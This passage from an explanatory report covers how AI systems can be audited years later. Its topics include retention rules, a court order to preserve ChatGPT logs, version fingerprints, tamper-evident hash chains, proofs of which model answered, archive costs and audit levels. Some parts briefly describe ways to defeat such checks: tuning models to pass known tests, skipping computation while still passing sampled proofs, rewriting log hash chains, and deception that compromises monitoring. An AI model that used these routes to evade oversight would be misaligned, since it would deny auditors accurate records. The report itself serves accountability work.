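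Each of these policies leaves a biased sample. People who discuss an illness or a legal problem are probably more likely to delete the conversation or refuse to let the company train on it. An auditor who studied Anthropic's five-year data would learn about users who agreed to training, who may have asked different questions and received different answers from other users.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also set separate limits for conversations that its automated checks had flagged as violating its rules. The company could keep the text for up to two years and the scores from the checks for up to seven. In year five, an auditor might therefore be able to count how often the checks had flagged users but have no text to judge whether the flags were correct.

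Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the AI company generally doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering. A hospital may want such a contract to protect its patients' privacy. An auditor can then examine the conversations only if the hospital saved them.

Records of internal tests are separate from API customers' data. OpenAI may not have found the Medicare breach until more than a month after it happened. If the 30-day retention limit it described for API customers had applied to those records, the evidence might already have been deleted.

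Anthropic made the clearest promise about weights in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model when retiring it. Keeping the weights makes a later replay possible in principle. But the promise doesn't include letting outsiders run the models, doesn't cover every filter, system prompt and piece of serving software that shaped the original answers, and offers little protection if the company fails.

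OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a much looser statement when the company retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, writing that it would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians. This is some evidence that GPT-4's weights survive, but it isn't a policy for other models. When a company publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can keep a copy, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer for one.

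The main commitment on evaluation records is the ten-year rule in the Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. The rule covers descriptions and results, so a company could comply without keeping every test transcript.

### Reasons to delete

Keeping everything would make audits easier, but it would also leave years of private conversations open to theft, misuse and curious staff. For example, colleagues who looked for abuse could read the Dutch benefits agency's notes on the parents it was helping.

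The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed period. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. An organisation that keeps logs longer must justify doing so. The GDPR allows longer storage for research, statistics and archives in the public interest, with safeguards. An organisation that planned a five-year evaluation from the start would have a stronger case for longer storage than one that kept every log in case it became useful.

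Data about ethnicity, health and other sensitive characteristics have stricter limits. The Omnibus lets more organisations use such data to look for bias, but they can't give other parties access and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An outside auditor may therefore be able to read the results of an old bias check but not repeat it without another source of group data, such as the aggregate figures that Statistics Netherlands supplied to DUO.

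#### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The two aims conflicted directly in a copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, and feared that users who had asked it for paywalled articles would be especially likely to delete those conversations. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

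The order covered ChatGPT's free version and its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, as well as API customers without a zero-retention contract. It did not cover OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu customers.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, and that the publishers were only speculating that the logs would help them. Some users tried to join the case to protect their conversations, but Judge Wang refused. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI also argued that the order conflicted with privacy law elsewhere. The GDPR makes exceptions to the right to deletion for legal duties and legal claims, but the exception for legal duties covers only those under EU or national law in Europe, so a company can't rely on it for an American order.

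OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, and the court formally approved the change in October. OpenAI resumed its usual deletion but had to keep the logs it had already preserved. These logs are an unusual record for an auditor because they include conversations that users had tried to delete. The order could not recover anything OpenAI had deleted before the order.

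The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, now has a similar power. Under the European Union's Omnibus, it can order a company to retain any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. This applies to the AI systems it supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. Like the American court, the Office cannot preserve records that have already been deleted.

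### An audit that begins in year five

Suppose the benefits office launches a new score in January 2028, handles 10,000 claims a year and deletes each log after six months. When an auditor arrives in July 2032, the office has scored 45,000 claims and has logs for 5,000 of them, or 11%, all from the first half of 2032.

If version 2 replaced version 1 in 2030, every surviving log comes from version 2. The supplier must still keep the technical documentation, so the auditor may be able to learn what version 1 was supposed to do. But the auditor can't use the logs to count the people version 1 wrongly flagged or compare how it treated men and women. Even a preserved copy of version 1 would be of limited use without the inputs from the years it was in use.

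The rule also makes it hard to check accuracy at any time, not only in year five. If investigators need nine months to establish whether the office overpaid a claim, the office will have deleted the log by then. Nobody can then compare the score with the outcome unless staff copied the score into the case file. Other outcomes, such as graduation from high school, aren't known until several years after the score.

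If negotiations over access take three months and the office keeps deleting logs, the auditor will lose half of the 5,000. Newer logs will replace them, but by then staff will know that an auditor is coming and may be working more carefully. The auditor should therefore ask the office to suspend deletion before discussing anything else.

Regulators face a similar mismatch. The AI Office has five years from the day an infringement ends to penalise it. If a high-risk system under its supervision broke the rules on one day in January 2028, the office could impose a fine until January 2033, but the company might lawfully have deleted that day's log in July 2028.

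## Records that would make later audits of frontier models possible

A frontier developer could follow every rule described so far and still be unable to tell, five years later, which version of its model gave a particular answer. Researchers have proposed records that would let the developer identify the version. Most take little work to create at the time, but nobody can recreate them later.

### Identifying the version behind an answer

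Facchini proposes that every response from a hosted model include the model name the customer requested, the model that actually answered, and a fingerprint (a short code that changes when the provider changes the service). If the benefits office saved these with each conversation, an auditor could sort the conversations by version before counting refusals or errors.

The provider could calculate the fingerprint from the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and retrieval settings together. Customers would then see that something had changed, even if the model's name stayed the same and the provider kept the details secret.

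Facchini advises organisations that use a model to save their test prompts and scoring rules, so that a later auditor can tell a change in the model from a change in the test. Facchini could repeat the 2025 funding audit with identical prompts only because the prompt files had survived.

Das and colleagues want government inventories to have permanent identifiers, links between entries that an agency has renamed, merged or split, and old answers that stay visible with their dates. When an agency reclassifies a system, it would state the old and new categories, the office responsible, the evidence it considered, and whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. A developer could do the same when it moves a model into a category with weaker safeguards. An auditor could then find out who made that judgement and check it against the test results.

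### Deciding which changes need a new audit

Facchini would tie new audits to events such as a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed fingerprint, rather than to the calendar. Abraham and Bucknall set out three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's test scores or refusals change beyond a set threshold, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then evaluate it fully again.
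- A behaviour trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part of the service such as a filter, the system prompt or the model's access to tools. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The component log would probably help a retrospective auditor most. It would supply the dated list of changes that outsiders now have to infer from test prompts, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's choice of threshold.

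Thresholds are harder to get right, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. If a provider must re-evaluate a model only when an update moves its refusal rate by 2 percentage points, ten updates of 1.5 points each could move the rate by 15 points without triggering a re-evaluation. Comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version would solve this, because the second update would bring the total to 3 points. Providers could also tune a model to pass the known tests while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving outsiders secret ones, but don't expect either to fully solve the problem.

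Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, such as all successive models from one provider. In the funding audit, the preference for elite universities persisted across models, but its average size across the six pitches ranged from 0.17 to 0.72 standard deviations, depending on the model. A fund could learn from a class audit that its next model will probably share the preference. Determining how much a particular founder lost in 2025 would still require a record of the model version used.

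### Recording decisions and approvals

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) returns to the proposal in *Decision Trace Schema* to keep a single record for each decision. The record has six parts and also covers connections to other systems and protection against tampering. An organisation can keep a light record of every decision and fuller records of a sample.

Solozobov also assessed how many of the six parts different systems supply by design. A system of fixed rules supplies five, one that combines machine learning with rules supplies three, machine learning alone supplies one, and a team of AI agents supplies none. These are judgements about typical designs, not measurements, but the result for agents is plausible. One agent may split a task among several others, each with its own temporary log, so no single record contains the decision. Solozobov would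 have each agent record the task it received, its limits, what it delegated and what it produced, with an identifier linking it to the others. The linked records would still have a gap wherever an outside company's model did part of the work and its API revealed nothing about how.

An auditor can miss an error even when the record is complete. In one of Solozobov's examples, a payment that should score 0.85 for fraud risk scores only 0.62 because the system uses stale data, so nobody reviews it. The log correctly shows the data the system received and the score it produced, so an auditor also needs the source data to discover the error.

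Records should also include the reasons for a launch. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose logging each approval and each waiver of a normal safeguard in the same sequence as technical events, along with the person responsible, the reason and any conditions. An auditor could then check whether an approval came before or after the launch, and who had accepted a known risk. The researchers built a small software library that does this logging with few changes to existing code. They acknowledge that the order of events doesn't prove that one caused another.

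### Making later alterations visible

Ojewale and colleagues protect the log with a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different code. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry 500 = H(contents of entry 500 + hash of entry 499)

If someone edits entry 500 in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 501. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes software that provides this protection, adding tens of microseconds per event, and that detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials. The mathematics of hash chains already implied this result, but the trials confirm that the software works.

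A company that controls an entire hash-chained log could edit an old entry and recalculate every later hash. It can make such edits detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service or a regulator. Hashes cannot reveal events that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start.

Customers could hold part of the evidence. *AEX* (2026) proposes adding digital signatures to responses from existing language-model APIs to link each request to its output. A claimant or a benefits office with a signed response could show years later what the provider had sent, even if the provider had deleted its copy.

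### Proving which model answered

A signature proves who made a statement about the model, but not that the statement is true. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reviews the alternatives. Special chips can certify which software they ran, but customers then have to trust the chip maker. A checker can repeat the calculation if they have the weights, the hidden prompts and the random seed, but outsiders never have these for a closed model.

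Song's solution uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify a statement without seeing the secrets behind it. The provider first publishes a code that commits it to particular weights, hidden prompts and settings. After each response, the provider produces a proof that a random sample of the calculations matches that commitment. If half the calculations in one group were wrong, the chance of 105 random checks missing all of them would be 0.5¹⁰⁵, or practically zero.

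At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half the work on every response and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth would require 2,073 checks across three groups instead of 315, and take about 6.6 times as long. Proofs are also slow to produce. One for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, though an ordinary processor can check a proof of that size in about a hundredth of a second. Song has not yet shown that this version of the system hides everything it should.

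Other methods may add much less overhead. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that adds 0.97% to the time needed to run LLaMA2. But LLaMA2's weights are public, so that figure doesn't show how much overhead the method would add if it also had to protect a closed model's secrets.

A proof would complete the chain of custody only if the company's safety report included the same commitment. Otherwise an auditor would know that the model had stayed the same, but not whether it was the one the company had tested.

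### Matching the records to the obstacles

| Obstacle | Record to keep | What a later auditor could do | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | Tamper-evident log of tests, launches, approvals and reasons | Compare what the company did with what it had announced | Events that nobody logged |
| Drifted data | Dated random sample of conversations, with the inputs the model received | Test another version on the questions people asked at the time | Changes in outcomes that nobody measured |
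| Silent updates | Version identifier in every response, component log, stored weights and settings | Separate results by version and replay old prompts | Whether the identifier was honest, unless there is a proof |
| Missing counterfactuals | Small random group kept off the system or on the old version, with later outcomes | Compare similar people whom the system or update did not affect | Effects that spread beyond the people using it |

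After an update, a developer with hundreds of millions of users could keep a random 0.1% of them on the old version for a month. This would still leave hundreds of thousands of people to compare with those who got the update. The developer shouldn't do this when the update fixes a serious fault.

Smaller organisations need to keep a larger share of people off a model to detect whether it causes harm. Suppose 10% of claimants make a mistake on their claim without the model's advice and 13% do with it. A benefits office with 10,000 claimants that kept 1% of them off the model would have only about a one in six chance of detecting this harm. To have a four in five chance, it would need to keep about 880 people off the model. It must also save a record of who was in each group and what happened to them.

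### Ten years of storage for one model

No published figures show what such an archive would cost a frontier developer, so this estimate uses a hypothetical chatbot. Its model has 2 trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, and the developer releases a new snapshot every three months. People have a billion conversations a day with the chatbot, averaging 20 kilobytes of text each.

| Record | Calculation | Size over ten years |
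|---|---|---|
| Weights of every snapshot | 40 × 4 TB | 160 TB |
| Settings, prompts and routing rules | 20 saves a day × 3,650 days × 10 MB | 0.7 TB |
| Filter models, replaced monthly | 120 × 20 GB | 2.4 TB |
| 0.1% of conversations | 3.65 billion × 20 KB | 73 TB |
| Total | | About 236 TB |

Three copies would take up about 708 terabytes, or 1.4% of the roughly 50 petabytes of logs that OpenAI was searching in September 2026. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the full amount for all ten years would cost about $1.7 million, which is less than the cost of four days of OpenAI's search.

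The estimate is sensitive to conversation length. If one in ten conversations were a long agent run of 2 megabytes, the sample would grow from 73 to about 796 terabytes. Storing an 8-megabyte proof for each sampled conversation would take about another 31 petabytes. At 450 seconds per proof, producing a million proofs a day would occupy about 5,200 graphics processors around the clock, and the 450-second figure comes from a model thousands of times smaller than this one.

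The archive also has to remain usable. In ten years, the original chips and software may be hard to find, and different hardware can slightly change a model's output. The developer should therefore save a fixed set of prompts with the model's original answers and token probabilities, so that an auditor who restores the model can check whether it still behaves as it did.

A 0.1% sample is good for estimating how often something happened. If a fault affected one conversation in 100,000, about ten cases would enter the archive every day. But a claimant with a complaint would have only a one in 1,000 chance of finding their conversation there. And if the benefits office's claimants held 10,000 conversations a year, the sample would contain about ten of them, too few to draw conclusions about the office. The developer could archive a minimum number of conversations for each customer, or the office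 could keep its own archive.

### How far the lessons from government systems apply

The scoring systems in the earlier sections each predicted something specific, such as whether a student would graduate. A language model answers questions about almost anything, so an auditor can't calculate a single error rate for it. The auditor has to choose a narrower question, such as whether the model gave claimants the correct deadline for an appeal. To answer it, the auditor needs both the conversation and the rules that applied when it took place.

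A benefits office that builds its own score can connect a version of the score to an outcome. If the office uses a hosted model instead, the provider's records show which snapshot answered, while the office's records show whether the claimant later lost money. An identifier shared by both sets of records would connect them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed references that let an auditor confirm such a link without either organisation handing over its full logs.

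Michigan's staff reviewed 62,784 fraud findings, but the hypothetical chatbot would add a million conversations to its archive every day, and people could read only a small fraction of them. An auditor would need AI models to classify most of the conversations, and would have to record which model version was used and have people check some of the classifications.

Some harms also develop over many conversations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should examine. Auditors could hardly detect addiction from a random sample of single conversations. They could detect it from the full conversation histories of a sample of users, but this would intrude much more on those users' privacy.

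Language models are easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor with the weights and the full prompt can run an old snapshot on a prompt it never received. This shows what version 1 would have output for the people who got version 2. It works only for the next answer, because the person might have replied differently to version 1. It also can't show what the person would have done afterwards.

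### Giving auditors access

Independent auditors need to be able to use these records. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for frontier developers and roughly estimate what the audits would cost.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Anything the company deliberately conceals |
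| 2 | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | All models' weights, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

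Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 audits for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Level 2 is the first at which auditors would confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. The auditors' conclusions would also state which version and safety settings they cover, and would lapse after a major change. If the auditors kept their working papers, someone investigating the same period years later would have evidence the company couldn't have edited.

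### Objections to keeping more

Privacy is the most serious objection, because the sample would contain 3.65 billion private conversations. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing hashes and summaries where possible, limiting access to the full text and logging every inspection. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a claimant's copy is genuine, but nobody can read the conversation from it. Hashes of short facts, such as nine-digit identity numbers, need extra protection because a computer can quickly try every possibility. Many conversations would identify the person even without names. A developer should therefore keep full text only for a limited sample and period, and let people delete their conversations. It could count the deletions so that an auditor knows how much of the sample is missing.

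Stored weights give thieves another target, and an old model may still be dangerous without its filters. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting retired weights and keeping them offline. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors run tests in secure environments that stop them from copying the model. An early trial of such a system with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only small models that were not in public use. Some risk remains, which is a good reason to keep the snapshots that people used rather than every intermediate version from training.

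Companies can reasonably object that logs and system prompts reveal trade secrets, but they already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, such as having auditors use monitored devices or work on company premises, and dividing an audit so that no one auditor sees everything. The public version of a report can leave out details that the board and, in some cases, regulators receive.

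Legal exposure may discourage record-keeping more than storage costs do, since a log that helps an auditor can also help someone suing the company. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for good-faith audits, and describe schemes that reduce penalties for companies that find a violation, disclose it promptly and correct it. Such protection must still allow injured people to claim compensation. Under the proposal, auditors should also draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, which gives companies a reason not to withhold records. Outside testers also face legal risk, and Abraham and Bucknall would protect them from contractual bans on benchmarking if their work is non-commercial, they explain their methods and they notify the provider.

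Finally, companies might produce all these records without anyone examining them. US agencies have already pasted the same justification into dozens of inventory entries, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Adding more fields to a form won't prevent this. Each year, an outside auditor could instead pick a few old conversations at random and ask the developer to identify the model version that produced each one, restore it and reproduce the answers. The developer would then discover missing records while it could still change what it keeps.
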